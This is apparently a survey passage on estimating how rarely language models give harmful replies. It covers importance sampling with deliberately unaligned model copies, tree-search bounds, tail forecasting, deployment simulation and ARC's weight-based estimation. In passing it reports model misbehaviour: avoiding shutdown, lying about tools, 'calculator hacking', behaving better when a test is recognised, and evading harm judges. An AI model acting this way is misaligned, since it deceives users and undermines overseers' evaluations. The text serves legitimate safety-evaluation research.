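To tune a proposal on harmful replies, a tester first has to find some, which may be impossible if they occur once in a billion replies. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training a copy of the model on a separate signal that tends to rise as a harmful reply becomes more likely. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original. Without it, the copy could learn to produce harmful replies in one unnatural way instead of the ways the original would. The strength of the penalty adjusts automatically when the importance ratios become too uneven. After training, the tester samples from the copy and reweights the results.

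Most of the test events required one particular token to appear somewhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. Yang and colleagues could calculate reliable reference values for these events because the model computes, at every position, the probability that the target token comes next, even if it then picks another token. Adding up these probabilities until the target first appears, and averaging the totals over ordinary texts, gives the probability of the event, even if the target never appears in those texts. For example, if the target has a chance of 2 × 10^-11 at each of 50 positions, the total is 10^-9. For the rarest events, the reference values had typical errors of about 1%.

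Yang and colleagues tested their method on events with probabilities as low as 10^-9 in GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). The method was trained on 38,400 texts for each event. On GPT-2, using 128 further samples, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 15 of the true value, on average across 60 events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7. For 50-token texts and events between 10^-8 and 10^-7, ordinary sampling would have needed about 950 times as much computing as the method, including its training, to get within a factor of ten.

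The gains were much smaller for combinations of words. When three particular words had to appear in any order, the method used one-eleventh as much computing as ordinary sampling for an event of probability 3.7 × 10^-6. For combinations more common than one in 10,000, ordinary sampling used less computing.

None of these events is harmful in itself. When the event is the output of a single token, the training signal is obvious because the model already computes that token's probability. For harmful medical advice, someone would have to devise a signal that rises for all its important forms. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their ratios can't reveal kinds of failure that never appeared in the samples.

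*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from physics that involves no training and no access to the weights. The method starts with one completion of a prompt, cuts it at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favors high scores on a chosen measure. After many rewrites, with the rule favoring high scores more strongly in some runs than in others, a statistical correction recovers how common each score is in ordinary output.

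Dorman and colleagues applied the method to TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories. They estimated how often a 100-token continuation would be very hard to read, according to a formula based on word and sentence length, and how often the model would write a continuation to which it assigned an extremely high or low probability. The estimates extend to probabilities orders of magnitude lower than 4.1 million ordinary continuations could measure. Those continuations were the only independent check, so estimates below about 2 × 10^-7 have not been independently checked. Doubling the run length changed some of the estimates for the rarest scores by nearly their full value, and the researchers consider them likely to be right only to an order of magnitude.

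Many of the least readable samples repeated one syllable, as in a character called "Trurururu". The model gave some of them a fairly high probability, although nothing like them occurs in children's stories.

Yang and colleagues also tried this method on their token events. It did well on moderately rare ones but never hit an event with a probability below about 10^-5, even with 38% more computing than their own method. They attribute this failure to the method's small, local rewrites, which rarely reach an isolated kind of text.

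Twisted sequential Monte Carlo writes many replies in parallel, one token at a time, and repeatedly copies the promising unfinished replies and drops the others, much as multilevel splitting does with inputs. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) trains "twist functions" to predict a reply's final score from its beginning. When the target behavior is very rare, there are hardly any examples to train them on. According to Xun and colleagues, *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) therefore trains them in stages, towards replies with higher and higher scores from a classifier. This only works if the classifier gives useful scores to replies that fall short of the behavior.

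*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) shows that twisted sampling can be very unstable. For one prompt, direct sampling estimated the event's probability at 9.06 × 10^-5. Twisted sampling gave 1.54 × 10^-4, with a spread more than three times that estimate, and 7.5% of its runs returned zero.

A tester can also use a less safe model without computing any ratios. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blended Qwen 3 4B in varying proportions with a version that rarely refuses. As the original model's share rose, the logarithm of the rate of harmful replies fell in roughly a straight line. They fitted the line to blends in which harmful replies were common enough to count, then extended it to estimate the original model's rate.

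Pernice and Aranguri tested the extended line on requests that had produced no harmful reply in 100 samples. The goal was to distinguish requests that would produce one within 100,000 samples from those that would not, and the extended line did this as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many replies. This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, which is easier than estimating the probabilities accurately. They warn that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may fail elsewhere, and a bend close to the original model would be hard to notice.

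### A lower bound that is certain

All of these methods give estimates, which may be too high or too low by an unknown amount, whereas Nazeri and colleagues compute bounds. The standard Clopper–Pearson interval has a lower end of zero whenever the sample contains no harmful reply, because no number of refusals can rule out that the model always refuses.

They get a positive lower bound by searching the tree of possible replies, in which each branch adds a token:

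1. Start with an empty reply.
2. Pick the most promising unfinished reply, judged by its probability and by how closely the model's internal state resembles its state during harmful replies.
3. Compute the probabilities of the next token and add the most likely continuations to the tree.
4. If a continuation is already harmful, add its probability to a running total and stop extending it.
5. Return to step 2 until half the computing budget is gone, then use the rest to complete the most promising replies.

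A reply that becomes harmful at its third token, after tokens of probability 0.002, 0.1 and 0.9, adds 0.002 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8 × 10^-4 to the total. The search never counts the same reply twice, so the total can't exceed the true elicitation probability. Bad guidance in step 2 makes the bound weaker but never wrong, and the bound needs no δ. It assumes that once a reply becomes harmful, it stays harmful however it continues.

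The table compares the two methods when Llama 3.2 3B is asked about making an explosive. Each method could use up to 1,000 tokens, and the model could choose only among the ten most likely tokens at each step. The temperature setting controls how often a model picks less likely tokens.

| Temperature | Lower bound from the tree | Clopper–Pearson interval (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.8 × 10^-19 | 0 to 3.8% |
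| 0.4 | 2.3 × 10^-10 | 0 to 4.2% |
| 0.6 | 7.8 × 10^-8 | 0 to 4.7% |
| 0.8 | 6.0 × 10^-7 | 0 to 4.9% |
| 1.0 | 4.3 × 10^-7 | 0 to 5.2% |

A lower bound of 6 × 10^-7 refutes the claim that the model never gives such a reply, and any claim with a tolerance below 6 × 10^-7. A lower bound of 10^-19 has no practical importance, because nobody will ever sample enough replies to expect one that rare. In another experiment, the search found an odd token that Phi-4 rarely produces but which leads to harmful replies. A developer could use such findings in further training.

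The upper limit matters more than the lower one for a safety claim, and the tree search doesn't improve it. The upper limits in the table correspond to only about 70 to 95 short replies. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million replies with none harmful, as in any other random test.

In principle, the tree could also provide an upper bound. If complete safe replies account for 95% of the total probability, harmful ones can't exceed 5%. But for a tolerance of one in a million, the search would have to account for all but a millionth of the total probability. This might be feasible if the model nearly always gives the same short refusal, but it would be very slow if the model words its refusals in thousands of ways.

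### When the judge of harm is wrong

A person or a program has to decide which replies are harmful. Nazeri and colleagues used short lists of forbidden words for this in three of their four experiments. In one of these, a reply to a question about hacking a neighbor's Wi-Fi warned that such hacking is illegal, but it counted as harmful because it then named Scapy, an ordinary networking tool. The bound holds for replies that contain a forbidden word, but not necessarily for harmful replies.

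A judge model can take context into account, but it makes mistakes, and even a low error rate can exceed the probability that the tester wants to measure. Suppose a prompt gets a harmful reply with probability 10^-5, and the judge catches 80% of harmful replies but also flags 0.1% of safe ones. A tester who samples a million replies can expect the following:

| | Replies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
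| Harmful | 10 | 8 |
| Safe | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

The judge flags about one reply in 1,000, so the estimate is 100 times too high. The tester could correct it by subtracting the judge's false alarm rate, but measuring that rate to within 10^-6, a tenth of the true probability, would take about a billion safe replies labelled without error.

Reading only the flagged replies takes far less time. At one minute each, a person could check all 1,008 in about 17 hours and would find the eight harmful ones. To find the other two, the reviewer would have to read the remaining 999,000 or so replies. Angell and colleagues add that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful replies that evade detection.

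False alarms may also affect their count of requests that got at least one harmful reply among 10,000. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, then 63% of requests with only safe replies would be counted. The judge seems to do better than this on Olmo-3-7B's replies. Only 17.9% of requests had a flagged reply, so if false alarms were equally likely for every request, their rate could be at most about 2 × 10^-5. The rate could be higher for the other models, whose replies may be harder to classify.

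Importance sampling makes false alarms rarer but more damaging. Suppose the tester instead draws 500 replies from a blend that gives a harmful reply half the time and a refusal the other half. The original model almost always refuses, so each refusal has a ratio of about 2. With the same judge, there is a 22% chance of at least one false alarm among the 250 refusals. One false alarm adds 2/500, or 0.004, to the estimate, which is 400 times the true probability.

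But a person can read all 500 replies in a working day, correct the false alarms and find the harmful replies that the judge missed. This check covers only the kinds of harm that the less safe version produces.

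## Forecasting deployment failures from small tests

If 1,000 random prompts produce no harmful reply, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure probability is below about 0.3%. The tester can learn more from the same prompts by measuring each one's elicitation probability instead of sampling a single reply. Some prompts come much closer to failure than others, and the pattern among the closest ones gives a hint about prompts too rare to appear in the test. Jones and colleagues compare this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the trend to predict the temperature further down.

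### Extreme value theory

Hydrologists have a similar problem when they estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from thirty years of records. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its main theorem concerns the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution. If the rescaled maximum settles into a stable pattern as the number of draws grows, that pattern must belong to one of three types:

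| Type | How large values behave | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | They become rarer roughly exponentially | Normal distribution |
| Fréchet | They become rarer more slowly, by a power law | Pareto distribution, often used for wealth |
| Reverse Weibull | They can't exceed a fixed limit | Uniform distribution |

A forecaster can therefore ignore most of the distribution, fit a simple curve to the largest values and extend it. But the forecaster can't tell from the theorem which type applies to a given set of data, or how many draws are needed before the pattern appears.

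### A straight line through ten scores

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A probability of 10^-6 has a score of −2.63, 10^-4 has −2.22 and 0.5 has 0.37. The score has no upper limit, so a forecast can rise forever without predicting a probability above 1.

They assume that the highest scores follow the Gumbel pattern. Under a Gumbel distribution with location μ and spread β, the chance of exceeding x is

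S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)).

When x is large, e^(−(x−μ)/β) is tiny. Since 1 − e^(−t) is almost exactly t for tiny t, S(x) is close to e^(−(x−μ)/β), and

log S(x) ≈ −x/β + μ/β.

This is a straight line in x. The forecast then takes five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probabilities of m test prompts and convert them to scores.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate the share of all prompts that score above each one. The usual estimate for the i-th highest is i/(m+1).
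3. Fit a line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares. The slope a is negative.
4. To find the score that one prompt in n exceeds, set S to 1/n and solve for the score: Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert this score back into a probability, exp(−e^(−Q(n))).

Together, the last two steps imply that −ln p is proportional to n^(1/a). Since a is negative, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

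Suppose that in a test of the pharmacy's bot, the riskiest 1% of questions have an overdose probability p of at least 10^-6, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10^-4. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls by one third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The line predicts that it will fall by the same fraction at each further tenfold step.

| How rare the question is | −ln p | Overdose probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 10^-6 (measured) |
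| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 10^-4 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% (forecast) |

One sampled reply to each of 1,000 such questions would almost certainly include no overdose.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of score. The measured probability rose a hundredfold from the first row to the second. Extending that trend instead would give a forecast of 1% at one in 10,000 and 100% at one in 100,000, and two measurements aren't enough to tell which trend is right. Jones and colleagues justify their choice by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the average −log p falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Trying more prompts and keeping the most dangerous one is also a kind of optimization, so they suggest that it may follow a similar law. The analogy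 is a reason to try the formula, but evidence that it works has to come from experiments.

Small measurement differences also change the forecast. If the second measured probability were 3 × 10^-5 instead of 10^-4, the forecast at one in 100,000 would be 0.3%, and if it were 3 × 10^-4, the forecast would be 6%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast still varies with which prompts are in the test.

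### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities:

- The **worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The forecast is the level that one query in n exceeds, so in the example it is 1.7% for 100,000 questions. The real maximum varies by chance around this level.
- The **behavior frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1%, the line in the example gives about one question in 51,000.
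- The **aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure in n queries. To forecast it, they draw n elicitation probabilities at random, taking the top 1/m from the line and the rest from the test, and combine them.

In the pharmacy example, the aggregate risk for 100,000 questions is about 12% if the line also holds for the less risky questions. This is much higher than the worst-query risk because many questions contribute a little. About 90% of the aggregate risk comes from the riskiest 0.1% of questions, for which the forecast relies entirely on the line.

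### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. In most experiments, they defined a failure as the model producing one particular sentence with harmful information, because they could compute that sentence's exact probability in a single pass through the model. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

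For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, a method they call log-normal. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Line through top ten scores | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the average error from about 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, but the log-normal method barely improved.

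The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimating less often is an advantage for a safety claim, but a forecast that is too low about a third of the time can't serve as an upper bound.

A harmful reply can take many forms, so the probability of one fixed sentence is a poor measure of danger. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no later prompt would be riskier than the worst one in the test. These deployments contained at most 10,000 prompts, and the behavior was much more common than in the larger experiment.

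They also gave a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as avoiding a shutdown. They randomly varied the system prompt, the instructions that set the model up for a particular job. Their forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. Developers most need a forecast when no system prompt in the test has pushed that probability above 50%. In those cases, the gap between the methods was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

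Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance sampling estimates of how often a model gives any harmful reply. Using 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests, they accurately predicted how risky the worst of the remaining 70% would be. But this simulated deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the test, so the result is only weak evidence about extrapolation.

### When the line is wrong

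The Claude models in these experiments date from 2024 and are several generations old. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tried the method on eleven newer open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. The prompts were real ones labeled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The elicitation probability was the chance that the reply would begin with an offensive word.

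With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. Each model's worst forecast across deployment sizes was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear trend as models got larger. This is a harsh test, because the ten highest scores are almost a quarter of the 44 and hardly an extreme tail. In another experiment on a similar score, Schwarzer and Niekum varied the size of the test and made each deployment ten times as large as the test. The forecast was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, but too high with 5,000 and 25,000. A developer therefore can't count on the method to err on the safe side.

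They trace the error to several causes, including chance, which tends to push forecasts upwards when the line is fitted to ten points. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but the average rarity of such a score on a logarithmic scale is one in 1,800, so the line is too steep. This may be why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. The true tail can also be curved, and if the scores rise faster than a straight line, the forecast is too low.

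The most dangerous error occurs when the test happens to miss a kind of prompt. Suppose every question that gives a weight in pounds has a 1% chance of leading the pharmacy's bot to recommend an overdose. In Germany, where one question in 10,000 uses pounds, a test of 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of containing none. The line then describes only the questions in kilograms. If it predicts a worst-query risk of 10^-8 for the next 100,000 questions, that forecast will be a million times too low, because about ten of them will be in pounds. A better curve wouldn't help, because the test scores contain no sign of the problem.

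Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose fine-tuning the model so that a line fitted to its results on a small test predicts its worst scores on a larger set. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error for a small model by a factor of 3.2 and changed its other behavior very little. The training needs a safeguard because a model can become more predictable by getting worse. When a model had to keep a password secret, training without the safeguard made the forecasts more accurate but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. Someone must also find a rare fault before a model can be trained on examples of it.

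The forecasts also require the test queries to come from the same distribution as the deployment queries. Jones and colleagues suggest approximating this with past queries or a small beta test. But Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference and still have very different worst queries, if the deployment is large enough. Their proof adds a dangerous kind of query that makes up two in every n queries. This hardly changes the average, but the worst of n queries is usually one of these.

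The experiments by Jones and colleagues also covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, whereas one day of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic is more than a million times larger than a test of 1,000 prompts. As they argue, forecasting for billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but each further tenfold increase brings in kinds of query that the test had almost no chance of including.

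Tail approximations can perform poorly even when the test hasn't missed a kind of query. Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, calculated how many samples it takes to estimate a rare probability to within 10% at 95% confidence. For a probability of one in a million, plain counting takes about 480 million. If the tester knows that the data follow an exponential distribution, their formula gives about 150,000. But for heavy-tailed data of the Fréchet type, fitting the standard curve from extreme value theory took more samples than counting for probabilities down to about one in a million, even when the data came from exactly the fitted family of curves. When the data only approximately matched that family, over a billion samples weren't enough.

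They also give an example of how much the choice of curve matters. For data with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, a normal distribution gives about a four-in-a-million chance of exceeding 16.3. A heavy-tailed curve fitted to the same data gives a chance about 1,000 times higher.

This doesn't refute the method of Jones and colleagues, which assumes a Gumbel tail and aims for the right order of magnitude rather than an error of 10%. But it does show that a test of 1,000 prompts can replace one of millions only if the assumption about the tail is right. The forecast has no stated confidence level to cover the chance that the assumption is wrong.

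### Rates in real traffic

Developers can compare forecasts with what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut off conversations with an older model after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders measured the rate of misbehavior in these replies and, after the new model's release, in its real conversations.

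These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The researchers finalized the forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the real rates.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
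| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The forecast was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, such as the tools available to the model. They estimate that without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So the change in users' conversations from one model to the next added fairly little error to the forecasts, which supports using past traffic as a stand-in for future traffic when a new version does much the same job. But a model with new abilities could attract quite different requests.

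OpenAI's ordinary pre-release tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, were a poor guide to real failure rates. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on the test for violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. In 13 cases where a real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the tests predicted the direction correctly seven times and the simulation twelve times. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation's predictions of the rates themselves were no better overall than assuming no change from GPT-5.2.

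Realistic prompts are also harder for a model to recognize as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and 5% of simulated ones. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its test scores come from the wrong distribution, and forecasts extrapolated from them will have the same error.

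The same graders produced both the forecasts and the real rates, so their false alarms would not show up as forecast errors. These false alarms matter most for rare behaviors such as extremism.

All the rates in the table are high enough to measure by counting, so they don't test whether a line can predict much rarer failures. Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehavior and found none. They calculate that they would probably have found any new kind that occurred more than about three times in 100,000 replies, if their audit recognizes every kind that appears at least ten times. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic, a failure just below that rate would happen about 75,000 times a day.

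## Estimating failure probability from the weights

Random tests, guided search and extrapolation all start by running the model on particular inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit behind Wu and Hilton's experiment, is trying to estimate failure probabilities by analyzing a model's weights instead. Such a mechanistic estimate is a best guess that can be too high or too low, unlike the bounds that Boetius and colleagues compute.

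ARC accepts a guess because some failures are easy to predict but practically impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes the SHA-256 hash of its input. Suppose the model misbehaves only if the first 100 bits of the hash are all zero. Finding a failing input would take about 2^100 attempts, but treating each bit as a coin toss gives an estimated failure probability of 2^-100, or about 10^-30. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) uses hash functions to argue that methods that only look for bad inputs can't solve the general problem.

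The estimate of 2^-100 is sensible even if no failing input exists. If the model takes 40-bit inputs, its true failure probability must be a multiple of 2^-40, so it can't be 2^-100. The true probability is almost certainly zero, since the chance that any of the 2^40 hashes starts with 100 zeros is about one in 10^18. The estimate is the average of the possible answers for someone who hasn't computed all the hashes.

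### The presumption of independence

Treating the bits as separate coin tosses is an example of the presumption of independence. Unless there is a known connection between two events, the estimator assumes that they are independent and multiplies their probabilities. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies this to a formula with three clauses:

(a or not c or d) and (not b or c or not e) and (b or not d or e).

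Suppose a model fails whenever this formula is true, and each variable is true half the time. A clause is false for only one of the eight settings of its three variables, so it is true with probability 7/8. Multiplying the probabilities of the three clauses gives an estimated failure probability of (7/8)^3, or about 0.67. The true value is 0.625, because 20 of the 32 settings of the five variables make the formula true.

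The estimate is slightly too high because no two of these clauses can be false together. For example, the first is false only when c is true, and the second only when c is false. Each clause therefore rules out four settings that the others don't, so together they rule out 12 and leave 20. If the clauses were independent, they would rule out some of the same settings, and more than 20 would remain.

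Assuming independence, when justified, can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a model whose output is catastrophic only if it meets three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10^-18. Measuring that directly would take about 10^18 runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million.

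Assuming independence when it is not justified can cause an error just as large. Take a formula with 100 variables and 300 clauses, each containing three different variables and no "not". Multiplying the clauses' probabilities gives (7/8)^300, or about 4 × 10^-18. But when more variables than usual are true, every clause is more likely to be true. ARC corrects for this by multiplying separately for each possible number of true variables, then averaging the results, weighted by the probability of each number. This raises the estimate to about 9 × 10^-8. If the formula describes when a model fails, multiplying the clauses' probabilities directly understates the risk by a factor of about 20 billion.

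### When two layers compute the same thing

An estimator can apply this idea to a network one layer at a time. It starts with a simple description of the inputs, such as a normal distribution, and uses the description of each layer's values to work out an approximate description of the next layer's. ARC considers this approach fundamentally flawed because each description leaves out how the network arrived at the values.

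Let h be a function that returns 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, with no visible pattern. A network's first layer passes on the input x together with h(x). Its second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results match. They always match, so the network outputs 1 on every input. But a layer-by-layer estimator treats the two results as independent coin tosses, so it estimates the probability of a match as 0.5 instead of 1. An estimator that detected the repeated calculation could use a single coin toss for both results and get the right answer, but it would have to analyze both layers together.

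Describing all the layers together causes another problem. An approximate description may include combinations of internal values that no real input produces. If the network checks its own values for consistency, the check passes on every real input, but the estimator would assign it some chance of failing.

Excluding every impossible combination would create the opposite problem. Consider a family of networks in which half never fail and half fail on exactly one of N inputs, and nobody can efficiently tell which are which. The sensible estimate for any of them is 1/(2N). But an estimator that allows only combinations produced by real inputs can't give a positive estimate without finding a failing input, which is the task ARC wants to avoid. ARC suggests tracking summary statistics, such as averages and correlations, that needn't correspond exactly to any real set of inputs.

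### Cumulant propagation

The most successful version of this so far is cumulant propagation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies it to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The weights are random, as they are before training starts, and the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The task is to estimate the average value of each output for one particular set of weights.

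Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K:

1. Start with the inputs, which have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
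2. Combine the cumulants with the layer's weights to get the cumulants of each neuron's weighted sum. This step introduces no new error.
3. Approximate the effect of the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, by the first few terms of a series of polynomials. Use these terms to calculate the cumulants of the neurons' outputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer. The first-order cumulants at the end of the network are the estimate.

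A tiny network shows where the error comes from. One neuron computes 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and another computes 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂. The two sums are independent, and each has a variance of 1. After the ReLU, each neuron's output has an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. A neuron in the next layer subtracts one output from the other, so its sum has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.68. If this sum were normally distributed, its average after the ReLU would be 0.33. The true average is 0.28, because the sum is far from normal (for instance, it is exactly zero a quarter of the time). Including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.31.

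In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of terms instead of two, which usually brings the sum much closer to a normal distribution. Wu and colleagues found that for wide networks, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width. To get this result, they had to correct for terms in which the same neuron appears more than once, because these don't shrink as the network gets wider. Without this correction and a related one, widening the network didn't reduce the error.

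Tracking higher orders takes a lot of computation, since a layer of 256 neurons has about 17 million third-order cumulants. A "factorized" version of the algorithm stores the highest-order cumulants in compressed form from the third order upwards, which makes it faster by roughly a factor of n without changing the answer.

### How it compares with sampling

Wu and colleagues proved that for any fixed number of layers, the factorized algorithm can reach a typical error of t in time proportional to n/t², where n is the network's width. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/t², so the algorithm is faster by a factor of n, up to a constant. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU and averages the error over random weights. It applies only when t is at most about 1/n, where sampling would need at least about n² runs. It also doesn't show how wide a network has to be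 before the algorithm is faster.

The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide and compared the estimates with averages over 17 billion random inputs. At a width of 256, the factorized versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because ARC hadn't optimized the code.

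The advantage was greater for rare events. In networks with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the neuron's sum exceeded 3, which made the average output the probability that it did. The algorithm used about as much computing as 5,695 random samples, which can't measure probabilities much below one in 5,695. Its relative error was under 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000, which is 100 times lower. Sampling would need roughly six million runs to do as well. The algorithm beat the alternatives the researchers tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below one in 5,695.

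These strong results are all for untrained networks. The 30% figure is an average over many random networks, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular one. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) acknowledges that the method relies on the weights being random. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm leaves those out, so it would be hard to detect a rare failure that depends on an unusual combination of many neurons.

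Wu and colleagues tried using the estimates for training. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by reducing the estimated difference between their outputs, without running either network on sampled inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the smaller network's weights stop being random as soon as training begins.

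ARC has related results for other problems. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) estimate quantities such as the fraction of settings of the variables that make a random formula true, but these problems also involve no training. In late 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, though not a full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the weights after that layer.

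### A public contest

In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs programming contests, invited the public to find better methods. Contestants received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate the networks' average outputs within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. They could use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC said that its own methods break down as networks get deeper, but that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

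Results from the first main phase, on networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, didn't support this. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, an informal survey by a participant, cites measurements in which the advantage of ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32. It also describes a hybrid method in which one contestant used calculated averages at the sixth layer to correct for chance variation in the sampled inputs, which improved the result by a factor of about 2.4.

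For the second phase, the organizers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, which this change cut from 1/8 to 1/64. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reported that a one-person team was then around tenth on the public leaderboard with a third-order version of ARC's method. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. Leaderboard positions were provisional, because AIcrowd bases the prize ranking on a separate run with new networks.

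### The matching sampling principle

ARC's larger conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that mechanistic estimation can always do at least as well as sampling if it has a good enough explanation of the network. The explanation is a piece of data in some formal language. It may be about as long as the list of weights and just as incomprehensible to people. In ARC's formulation, M(c, x) is the network's output, x is the random input and c is a randomly chosen context, which works like a question about the network. For every architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights a short enough explanation, such that for any N:

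- G takes at most about as long as N runs of the network.
- On average over c, the squared error of G is at most 1/N times the variance of M(c, x) over x, which is the error that N random samples would give.
- G is mechanistic.

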